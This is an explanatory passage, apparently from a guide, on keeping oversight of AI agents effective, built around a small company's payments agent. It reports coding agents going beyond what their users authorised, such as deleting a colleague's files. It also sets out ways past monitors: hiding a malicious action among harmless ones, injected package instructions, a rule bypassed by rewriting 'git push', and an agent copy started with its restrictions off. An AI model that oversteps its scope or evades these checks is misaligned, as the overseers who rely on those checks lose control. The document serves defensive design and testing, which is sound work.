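
The company can start by sorting actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the same principle for a coding agent, where everyday low-risk actions go ahead and higher-risk ones stop for review.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Largest likely loss | What the agent does |
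|---|---|---|---|
| Move a newsletter to a folder that keeps it for 30 days | Yes | None | Acts and logs it |
| Pay an ordinary amount into a known supplier's usual account | Sometimes | A few hundred pounds | Acts, within a daily limit |
| Pay a new payee | Rarely | The whole invoice | Asks the office manager |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Not once money has gone | Every later payment to that supplier | Refers it to the finance director |

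An operator can also make an action safer instead of requiring the AI to ask first, as in the first row. If deleted mail stays recoverable for a month, the company can openly drop the rule that the AI must ask before deleting it.

Sorting actions by whether they need approval can remove most approval requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions by coding agents stayed within a sandbox. Under manual approval, only the other 720 would have interrupted a user.

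Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats the reviewer's attention as a limited budget that every request uses up, whether or not it is dangerous. Turan labelled 125 possible actions by a coding agent, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and had a model score their risk. Actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer who made no mistakes until she reached her capacity, C. After that, her chance of catching a dangerous action at request number n was

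max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (n − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches 90% of dangerous actions at the 30th request but only 20% from the 65th onwards. When the system sent her every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent her only the riskiest 64% of actions, the share that got through fell to 42%, even though some dangerous actions skipped review.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a system that referred 88% of routine actions let the attack through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A system that referred 26% of them reached that rate after about 100.

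These results come from modelling rather than trials with people, and the main one depends on the assumption that the reviewer's attention declines. If her catch rate were low but steady, sending her everything would always be safest, because even a careless review catches some problems. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers did fall, but from about 17% to 5%, whereas Turan's simulated reviewer starts at 100%.

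Sorting requests gives the office manager time to check the risky ones properly, but she and the company still have to use it that way. Suppose sorting cuts the requests she sees from 300 a day to 15, and 90% of the dangerous ones are among the 15. If she still catches only 17% of the dangerous requests she sees, about 0.25 a day get through, roughly as many as before. If she uses the extra time to open invoices and phone suppliers, and so catches 80%, about 0.08 a day get through.

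It is also hard to agree on which actions belong in which group. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles. It labeled 45 safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 safe as a pragmatic one. A fraudster will also try to make a request fit the group that nobody checks, for example by requesting a small payment that appears to go to a known supplier.

### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

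An automated reviewer can look at every request without getting tired. Claude Code's version, called auto mode, has been the default for many users since August 2026. Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out what happens when the agent wants to act:

1. Claude Code applies the user's permission rules, which can block an action, allow it or force a prompt.
2. It lets the agent read most files and edit files in its working folder.
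3. It sends nearly everything else, including most shell commands, to a separate model called the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once she approves an action.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions. In its usual form, it does not receive the agent's explanations, because they could persuade it to make a bad decision. It also does not receive the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. Anthropic accepts that the classifier therefore lacks some useful information. For example, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or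 made it up.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick first check tends to block actions, and a slower second check re-examines whatever the first one blocked. In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, the first check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%. It also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, but they were real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted.

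The classifier is supposed to never approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. To do that, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The user can lift other blocks by describing the exact action. For example, a user who permits the agent to "force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) must also name the branch (the version of the project) that it may overwrite.

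Returning to manual approval works only if someone is there to answer. In March, Anthropic's design ended an unattended session when the session reached the limit on blocked actions. According to the current documentation, the blocked action fails and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex judges only the actions that would otherwise need approval, and OpenAI says that turning it on does not widen the sandbox. In OpenAI's internal snapshot, the reviewer denied 7 of the 720 actions it reviewed. The agent found another way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three.

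The reviewer approved about 99% of real requests, compared with 97% for Claude Code's human users. Yet in a separate test it denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped. The two products differ, but the comparison is another reason not to judge a reviewer by its approval rate.

### Results in the field and under attack

The closest thing to a field result is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Harm counted as serious if a model rated it at least 7 out of 10, roughly the level of deleting records from a live database. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

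Another problem is that these figures are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall, at 0.072% of sessions compared with 0.063% of manual sessions. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published figures don't rule it out.

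Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the system by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it got better at catching attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

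In another test, the company Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, such attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average. The agents' own resistance therefore explains most of this result, so the test gives little evidence of how much the classifier adds.

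### When the reviewer doesn't know the limits of the job

Automated reviewers did much worse when independent researchers gave the agents vague instructions. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 routine jobs. In one job, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files as well, and the reviewer approves.

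The three reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the actions that went beyond the job. But in 132 of 143 cases, the action broke a rule that was in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and resubmitted the same actions.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, limits unstated | Limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, limits unstated | Limits stated |
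|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating clear limits helped the agents even more. When the agents repeated all the jobs with the limits stated, none tried to exceed them in 384 runs. Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not have this benefit.

The percentages are rough, since Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. The test also used deliberately ambiguous jobs, and the added sentences came from the answer key. A real user would have to think of the limits herself, and Yang and colleagues did not test incomplete or mistaken limits.

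Codex's reviewer sometimes approved actions despite stated limits. In one run, it identified 30 medium-risk actions for which the user had given little authority but approved 16 of them, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible.

An automated reviewer can also miss harm that the command doesn't show. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which might delete only files that the computer can recreate in one project, but delete the source code in another.

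The Caper system runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed, and undoes the command if the model flags a problem. It was tested on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly damaged files. Of these tasks, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode's own classifier, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced it. Caper stopped only 2% of the matching harmless tasks and added about half a second to each command it allowed. These runs used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier, so Anthropic's usual set-up might have done better.

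A company can't rehearse a payment like this, because undoing a command in the copy would not bring the money back. But Wu and colleagues' approach suggests a simple improvement, which is for the payment software to show the reviewer the account that will receive the money instead of relying on the agent's description.

### Is replacing the person itself an erosion?

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but objects that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He worries most about attackers. For example, a software package's instructions could tell the agent to download some files before running the tests, using a program that also steals the user's data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's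 results and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

An attacker can also keep trying until an attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently had an 11% chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 69% chance of at least one success. In practice, attempts are not independent, and the return to manual approval after repeated blocks is meant to stop such persistence. Still, an average catch rate offers limited assurance against someone who learns from failure.

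Replacing the person can itself be an erosion, depending partly on who made the decision. Anthropic made the change openly, announcing and explaining it and letting users switch back. But a customer's policy may still require a person to approve every command. If an update changes the default and nobody at that company notices, its practice departs from its policy without anyone there having decided that it should. Claude Code shows a notice the first time this happens, but the developer who sees it may not be responsible for the policy. A company can prevent the problem by locking the mode centrally.

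Anthropic replies that the human check was already weak, citing the 97% approval rate. It reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure Anthropic tested. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, adds that approving every command becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

This is a good argument for replacing a reviewer who clicks through prompts, but not one who reads them. Anthropic's engineers acknowledged in March that for a careful reviewer the switch is "arguably a regression", and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Inattentive reviewers may think they are careful, so an operator should not rely on reviewers' own assessments of their care when deciding whom to replace.

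### Limits outside the model

Willison's preference suggests using limits that don't depend on a person's or a model's judgement at the time. In Claude Code, an administrator can write a rule that blocks a type of action before it reaches the classifier, and nothing the user says later can override it. An instruction in the conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", is weaker because the classifier enforces it only while the message remains in the session, and compaction can remove it.

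The payments agent could use an account that has a daily limit and can't change suppliers' bank details. Only the finance director's login would allow those changes, so an office manager couldn't skip the escalation rule.

Limits also reduce the loss from requests that everyone misses. Suppose each missed request costs £5,000. The company would lose about £1,300 a day on average with the office manager alone, and about £165 with an automated reviewer that has an 89% catch rate. If the bank capped the loss from each missed request at £500, the company would lose about £130 a day with the office manager alone, slightly less than with the automated reviewer and no cap. With the automated reviewer and the cap, it would lose about £17. The cap would have to cover related payments together, or a fraudster could split one large invoice into ten small ones.

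Such limits take work to maintain. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new thing the agent needs to do. Frustrated users also find ways around the limits. Trębacz and colleagues came across one user whose settings allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the restrictions turned off.

A rule can also miss an action it was meant to cover. Anthropic's *Auto mode config* warns that a rule requiring approval for commands beginning with `git push` does not apply if the agent writes the same command as `git -C <dir> push`.

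Many written rules have no software equivalent. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written for Claude Code. Using a model, it estimated that the tool's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, and human checks suggested that even this was too high. A control can block a particular file or command, but it can't detect every secret covered by "never commit secrets".

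### Approvals that lapse when something changes

Suppose the office manager approves a £240 payment to Brightwater Labels, but before paying, the agent reads another email and changes the account number. The money would then go to an account she never approved. Software can prevent this by tying her approval to the exact payee, account, amount and invoice, and letting the agent use it only once.

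The simplest version cancels every approval when any detail changes, which creates more requests. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep the approvals that still apply. The system records each approval, the facts it relied on, and the links between them, and gives every entry a version number. When an entry changes, the system cancels only the approvals that depend on it. Just before acting, it checks that every version still matches.

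For example, a traveller authorises an agent to spend up to $100 on a flight that costs $80. If the fare rises to $120, the permission to pay no longer applies, and the system asks her about the $20 above her limit. It doesn't ask again about the date or another passenger's ticket.

In simulated airline and retail tasks with three models, this reduced the number of runs with an unsafe or unauthorised change from 75 to 8, out of 492. A second test changed the facts or permissions after approval. Reusing the old approval led to unsafe actions in 702 cases, while the new system allowed none. Starting again from scratch was also safe, but it needed so many answers from the user that, with a limit of four, only 25% of cases ended correctly, compared with 91.7% for the new system.

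The main tests used simulated users. The method also depends on someone correctly specifying which facts each action relies on. If the company forgot to list the account number, a change of account would not cancel the approval. Nor can the method make the office manager read what she approves. It guarantees that the agent makes the payment she approved, so it does little to protect the company if she approved a forgery.

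The test of outdated approvals is also the best available evidence for permissions that expire, but it covers only changes in facts, so it can't show how long a permission should last. If permissions for 60 suppliers expire every three months, the office manager gets 240 renewals a year, and if they all expire on the same morning, she will probably approve them in one go. It would make more sense for a permission to lapse when the account number or the agent's model changes, with an expiry date to cover changes nobody thought to list.

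### Reviewing the whole plan

Claude Code's users object to plans far more often than to single commands, so an operator can ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each command. In plan mode, the agent studies the project and proposes changes, and in most sessions it can't edit anything until the user approves them.

One decision can then replace dozens. A plan also gives the user a place to state the limits that were missing from Yang and colleagues' original requests. For the payments agent, the plan might include the rule "pay only invoices that match an order, and only to the account on file". An automated reviewer could then check each payment against that rule.

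But a plan is only a statement of what the agent intends to do. Approving one in Claude Code also changes the rules for what follows, because one of the options lets the agent carry out the plan in auto mode. The user can also approve a plan by accident, because Shift+Tab, which normally switches between modes, approves the plan if she presses it while the plan is awaiting approval.

Nobody has reported how often users notice a dangerous step in a plan. The company's office manager would find a daily plan listing 300 payments no easier to check than 300 separate requests, and would need a short list of exceptions, such as new accounts and invoices without orders.

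Plan review can also fade with routine, and some designs would speed this up. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns how much supervision its user wants. In one test, a simulated user who had approved 95% of earlier requests no longer had to approve low-risk plans, though warning signs such as security-sensitive files still triggered a check. However, if a user approved requests out of fatigue, the agent would learn to ask that tired reviewer less often instead of finding a better reviewer.

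### Prompts that vary or need a real answer

A prompt whose appearance keeps changing is harder to ignore. In the phone experiment by Vance and colleagues, varying the warnings prevented about two thirds of the decline in refusals over three weeks.

That is a large benefit for an easy change, but even the students who saw varied warnings became less careful, and they saw only a handful a day. The office manager would see 300 requests, and a new layout wouldn't help her judge whether an invoice is genuine.

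A prompt can also require information that she can get only by checking. Before paying a new account, she might have to type its last four digits from the original contract. The agent must not show her those digits, or she will copy them. At 20 seconds per check, checking all 300 requests would take 100 minutes a day, while checking five would take less than two minutes.

Claude Code similarly requires a user to name the exact action to lift some blocks. Anthropic has not published a catch rate for this requirement, though such prompts plausibly improve attention. People can also learn to answer them automatically, as they do with passwords, so an operator can't assume that any benefit will last.

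### What to expect at 300 requests a day

At the 89% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, an automated reviewer would miss one of the company's dangerous requests about every six weeks, compared with one every four days. The result depends heavily on which test the catch rate comes from. The table applies catch rates from several tests to 75 dangerous requests a year.

| Who reviews, and where the rate comes from | Dangerous requests missed per year | Harmless requests stopped per day |
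|---|---|---|
| Person, Anthropic's experiment | 65 | Not reported |
| Auto mode, the same experiment | 8 | Not reported |
| Auto mode, Anthropic's 52 real cases | 13 | 1 |
| Auto mode, Yang and colleagues, limits unstated | 50 | About 125 |
| Auto mode, Yang and colleagues, limits stated | 6 | 6 |

None of these rates comes from data on payments. The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, whereas a competent forgery looks like an ordinary invoice. The rate of 1 in 1,000 is also an assumption, and if the true rate were ten times as high, there would be ten times as many misses.

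An automated invoice reviewer's misses may come in clusters. If one forged invoice gets past the reviewer, the forger can send others like it, and the reviewer will probably approve those too. The company should therefore also have payment limits and a finance director who still phones suppliers. It should measure the reviewer's catch rate by planting test forgeries among its own invoices.

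## Testing and renewing safeguards in use

Planting forgeries is still useful even though the company logs every approval, because the log records only that the office manager clicked "approve". An approval she gave after ten minutes of checks on day 1 looks the same in the log as one she gave after two seconds on day 90. If the payment tool requires her approval before paying a new payee, the log will be complete however little she reads.

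Adding a form wouldn't solve this. Ticking "invoice checked" takes a second whether or not she has opened the invoice.

### What a hospital recorded and what its cameras showed

Operating teams around the world go through a World Health Organization safety checklist before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They are supposed to say the items aloud so that everyone hears them. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared electronic records with video and sound recordings for 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen. According to the records, staff had completed 89% of the items, but on the recordings the researchers heard them cover 47% at the right time.

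| Item | Marked as done | Heard on the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the patient's identity before the first cut | 100% | 100% |
| Introduce the team | 96% | 7% |
| Confirm the patient's position | 96% | 0% |
| Discuss whether the patient needs antibiotics | 69% | 11% |
| Count needles, instruments and sponges at the end | 100% | 42% |

Part of the gap comes from how strictly the researchers counted. Staff counted the instruments and sponges in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before they closed the wound, which was too early to qualify. They also checked the anaesthesia machine without announcing it, and when they discussed the patient's position, it was earlier than the form requires. The 47% therefore understates how much checking took place. But team introductions have to be spoken, so silent checking cannot explain why the records were wrong about them in nearly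 every operation.

The study covers one operating room in 2021, so it can't show whether staff had once followed the checklist more closely. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* found the paper form in 93% of patients' charts, but only 22% of the forms were complete.

Unreliable records also make it hard to judge whether a safeguard is worth having. Møller and colleagues describe a study of 101 hospitals in Ontario that reported using the checklist 98% of the time, yet deaths and complications did not fall. Critics replied that the 98% was self-reported and that staff had received no formal training. If they were right, the study may have measured the effect of a checklist that many teams barely used. A company that relies on its own compliance records could abolish a useful rule because it seemed to have no effect.

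### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

Some changes in the records can still tell the company where to look. None of them proves that a safeguard has failed.

| Warning sign | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time falls while the approval rate stays the same | She has stopped reading | She has become faster, or the requests are clearer | Repeat the checks on 20 approved requests |
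| Review time doesn't grow with complexity | She gives everything the same glance | The software already highlights what matters | Compare her times for one invoice and for six |
| She disagrees with the agent less often | She accepts whatever it proposes | The agent makes fewer mistakes | Plant mistakes at a known rate |
| The list of standing permissions grows | Requests are disappearing that someone should see | The company has deliberately approved narrow, safe actions | Find out who granted each permission and why |
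| Escalations fall below the expected number | People have stopped referring cases | Fewer cases arose | Compare referrals with the payment system's list of changed accounts |

Review times are more useful for detecting bad reviews than for confirming good ones. If nobody can open and read an invoice in under eight seconds, a reviewer who approves one after two seconds didn't read it, unless she had seen it earlier. An approval after four minutes is only weak evidence that she read the invoice, because she might have been on the phone.

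Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. People can also manipulate a measure once they know about it. If the office manager learns that the company tracks her review times, she can leave each request open while she does something else.

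A warning sign helps only if somebody has decided beforehand how to respond to it. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds that limit, the operator must slow the agent down, pause its less important work or add reviewers.

### Rotation, practice and separate roles

Mitchell and colleagues also propose a set of measures to keep reviewers attentive and skilled. Theirs is a position paper, so it argues for a view from earlier research on automation and does not test the measures on people supervising agents. Four of the proposals would change how the example company organises its work:

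- **Rotation.** Reviewers move between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. Two employees could take alternate weeks approving payments.
- **Practice without AI.** Reviewers regularly do the underlying work themselves. The office manager might prepare ten payments a month from the original invoices, so that she remembers what a normal one looks like.
- **Separate roles.** The person who approves an action should not benefit from its approval. Someone who ordered labels and wants them quickly should not approve the payment to the printer.
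- **A decision before the recommendation.** The reviewer records her own view before she sees the agent's, which makes her less likely to simply agree with it.

The Bedford crash is some evidence for rotation, because the two pilots rarely flew with anyone who might have objected to the skipped check. But rotation works best if a newcomer learns the written rule rather than the current office manager's shortcuts.

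The proposals are harder for a small company to carry out, since it may have only one person who understands the accounts. Reviewers may not welcome them either. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people like systems less when those systems discourage them from relying too heavily on AI. But several of the measures, such as scheduled changes of reviewer, work even when a reviewer doesn't notice that her attention has slipped.

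### Fake weapons in real luggage

Seeded tests are harmless imitations of dangerous requests, inserted into ordinary work to see whether a reviewer catches them. Airports have used similar tests for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing them in 2000, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). As a passenger's bag goes through the X-ray machine, software can add a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture. If the screener presses a button to report a weapon, the machine reveals whether it was a test. If it wasn't, the security team treats the object as a real threat.

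The share of test images that a screener reports directly measures the catch rate, because the airport knows which bags contained a test image. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined about 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software had added an image to 2.9% of bags.

Screeners who scored better on the test images also did better across nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. When a screener's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of finding the real item were about 1.5 times as high. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the test images. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing screeners, or the same screeners at different times, than for estimating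 what share of real weapons a screener would find.

Seeded tests may also improve the reviewer's work, because she sees dangerous cases more often and learns immediately when she has missed one. Suppose the company's office manager now sees 15 requests a day, of which about 1.8% are really dangerous, as in the earlier sorting example. Adding 36 forgeries a quarter would raise the share she should refuse to about 5.4%.

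The tests also give her a personal reason to read. Reading a request takes her 10 seconds. If each missed forgery leads to a 15-minute conversation with the finance director, and reading would reveal 80% of the forgeries, it saves her about 27 seconds on average, so it would be worth her time even if no real fraudster ever wrote to the company.

The evidence that seeded tests improve the detection of real threats is weaker than the evidence that they measure it. In laboratory experiments, planted targets mainly helped people detect other targets of the same kind. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, argue that regular feedback could improve detection, but they did not test this. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over the four years, either because screeners became more skilled or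 because they had seen the same images before. The study had no comparison airport without the tests.

### How many tests the company needs

Suppose the office manager normally catches 80% of forgeries, and the finance director wants to know if this falls to 50%. The director compares two quarters and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a change when there was none. If the fall is real, the director wants an 80% chance of detecting it, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of tests needed in each quarter is about

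(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5)² ≈ 36

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the two results would vary by chance, and the last is the size of the fall. A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 39.

Detecting smaller changes takes far more tests. A fall from 80% to 70%, for example, would take about 290 tests a quarter, or nearly one for every three real requests. The company has to accept that it may miss a modest decline in attention, although it will notice a collapse.

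At 15 requests a day, 36 tests would be just under 4% of the requests the office manager sees, similar to the share at airports. When the company was smaller, she answered only 300 requests in 90 days, and 36 tests would have been more than one in ten. A business of that size could spread the tests over a year, but would take longer to notice a problem.

Thirty-six tests are too few to compare one employee with another. Buser and colleagues found that each screener needed about 100 images before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. By the same formula, the figure for 36 images would be about 46%, so more than half would be due to chance. They recommend at least 80% when a result has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining.

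The company should also plant some unusual but genuine requests, such as one from a real supplier with a new name, to check that she doesn't refuse requests just because they are odd.

### Deception, resentment and tests that look like tests

A seeded test deceives an employee, who may resent it, especially if her employer uses it to catch her out. The company can reduce the deception by telling her that it plants forgeries and why, while keeping the timing secret. The airport's screeners knew about their tests. Individual tests still need to be secret because people may take more care when they know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* makes this point about forensic laboratories.

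Houston's forensic laboratory has shown that disguised tests can work with experienced staff. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality team invented cases and submitted them as if they came from the police. Analysts completed 901 test cases from 2015 to 2018 and identified 51 of them as tests. Some forms had suspiciously neat handwriting, so the quality team began writing with their other hand. One examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection.

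The laboratory gave analysts a gift card for correctly identifying a test and charged them $1 for a wrong guess. Analysts had to explain what had given the test away, which gave the laboratory useful information about the weaknesses of its tests. The scheme also made analysts more alert to tests, which may have made their work slightly less typical.

Recognisable tests can inflate the catch rate. If the office manager recognises a third of the test forgeries as tests and catches half of the rest, she will score 67% but catch only 50% of real forgeries. Airports have this problem too. In the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners rated 600 test images, and about a third of the images showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners might learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons.

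After catching a suspicious request, a reviewer can make the more dangerous mistake of approving it because it is not a test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it added no test image. The payment software should therefore never treat "not a test" as permission to pay. A suspicious request that is not a test still needs the full check.

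Realistic tests also take work. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like Houston's needs at least two full-time staff. The company's programme is much smaller, but if each forgery takes 20 minutes to prepare, the 36 needed each quarter will take 12 hours. Someone also has to make sure that the payment tool can't send money to a test account, and that the expected answer to each test is correct. In Houston, the quality team once contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine. The analyst correctly reported both drugs, although the team had expected only cocaine.

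### Following a case to the person who must act

Testing an escalation rule means sending a case through the whole route. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, tested company hotlines for reporting misconduct this way, sending four inquiries to each of nearly 250 firms. One firm in five had a fault that hindered reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong website. These firms could have received no reports for years and taken that as a sign of good conduct.

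More than 90% of the firms answered promptly, which counts against the suspicion that most hotlines are just for show. But a prompt answer doesn't mean anyone investigates. Soltes quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, where more than seven hotline calls over two years were about the same theft. The scheme cost over $100,000, and the manager thought investigating the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

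US Justice Department guidance from 2020, quoted by JD Supra, tells prosecutors to ask whether a company's hotline has ever been used. The example company also needs to know whether each step of its escalation rule works. It could arrange for a friendly supplier to send an email announcing new bank details, and count the drill as a success only if the agent flags the email, the office manager refers it to the finance director, and the supplier receives the director's call on the number in the original contract.

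Houston's test cases revealed this kind of gap between steps. On one police form, a ticked box requested fingerprint analysis in addition to a drug test. A supervisor and an analyst both missed the box, so the laboratory added another check.

One drill is enough to reveal a dead mailbox, but a few successful drills don't prove that a rule is reliable. A rule that works only 53% of the time still has about an 8% chance of passing four drills in a row.

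### Checking the agent's instructions and reports

Compaction can remove a standing instruction without anyone noticing, so the company should test for this in a copy of the system with a fake mailbox and no access to real money. The tester gives the agent its normal rules, makes it work until the harness has compacted the session, and then asks it to tidy the inbox. The tester checks whether "ask before deleting" is still in the text that the model receives, and also whether the agent does ask, since agents sometimes break a rule even when it is in that text.

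These tests are easy to repeat, and the company will need many of them. If the agent fails in a share p of sessions, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent sessions is (1 − p)^n. After 30 sessions without a failure, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 sessions without a failure. The sessions should differ in length and content, because continuing the same summary 300 times would mostly test that one summary.

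To test disclosures, Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's account of its work with the raw log. They also suggest giving the agent a task it can't complete, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether it admits this. Reid and colleagues propose testing whether reviewers can reconstruct what happened in a finished piece of work and say where someone could have stepped in. If the finance director can't tell from a payment notice which invoice had no order, the notice is too short, even if every word is true.

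### A schedule for the payments agent

Nobody has established how often to run such tests. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, leave open whether an operator should repeat them after every system update or change of staff. Because testing real oversight is expensive, they suggest starting with a checklist and running tests only if the result is unclear. That would save money, but Copenhagen's records show the risk. The hospital had recorded the check before the first cut in all 45 operations, so a review of the paperwork would have given no reason to test further.

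The example company could use this schedule. Its outside accountant would test the office manager and the finance director, so that neither tests their own work.

| When | What to check | Who checks | What counts as a bad result | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | Warning signs, and ten payment notices against the log | Finance director | An unexplained change or a missing detail | The director repeats 20 checks, and the IT contractor corrects the notices |
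| Every quarter | 36 forged requests | Accountant | The office manager catches 23 or fewer | The director lowers the payment limit, reduces her workload and repeats the test |
| Every quarter | One change of bank details | Accountant | Nobody phones the supplier | The company's owner, since the director may be at fault |
| Every quarter | All standing permissions | Finance director | Nobody can explain one | The director cancels it |
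| After a change of model or software | 300 sessions with compaction | IT contractor | Any deletion or payment without approval | The contractor locks the tool until the agent passes |
| Every year, and when staff change | Every written rule | Owner and finance director | Practice and policy differ | The owner decides which of them to change |

The limit of 23 separates good and bad performance quite well. An office manager who catches 80% of forgeries would score 23 or lower only about 2% of the time, while one who catches 50% would do so about 97% of the time. Comparing a result with a fixed limit is more decisive than comparing two quarters, because only one of the two numbers is uncertain.

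After a bad result, the director should first find out why the office manager missed the forgeries. If the requests left out the account number, retraining her would not help. If she had 60 requests to answer that day, the company needs to send her fewer.

Sometimes the right response is to change the rule. The Copenhagen teams discussed the patient's position before the anaesthetic, while the checklist placed this check afterwards. If checking earlier is just as safe, the hospital should move the item to that point in the checklist instead of training staff to repeat the check.

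A rule can be removed when the danger has gone or another safeguard covers it. Two years without catching anything is not enough reason, because real frauds may be rare. Seeded tests give better evidence. If the office manager catches most of the forgeries that the automated reviewer misses, her check is valuable even in a year without fraud. If she catches none of them over several quarters, and attempts to improve her review have failed, the company should replace her approval with something that works, such as a call to every new payee. If the old rule stayed on paper, customers and colleagues could rely on a check that nobody performs.

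The rule that the agent must ask before deleting mail is easier to retire once deleted messages stay recoverable for 30 days. The owner can remove it from the policy and the agent's instructions on the same day. The record of the decision should include the condition that the rule returns if the company shortens the 30-day recovery period.
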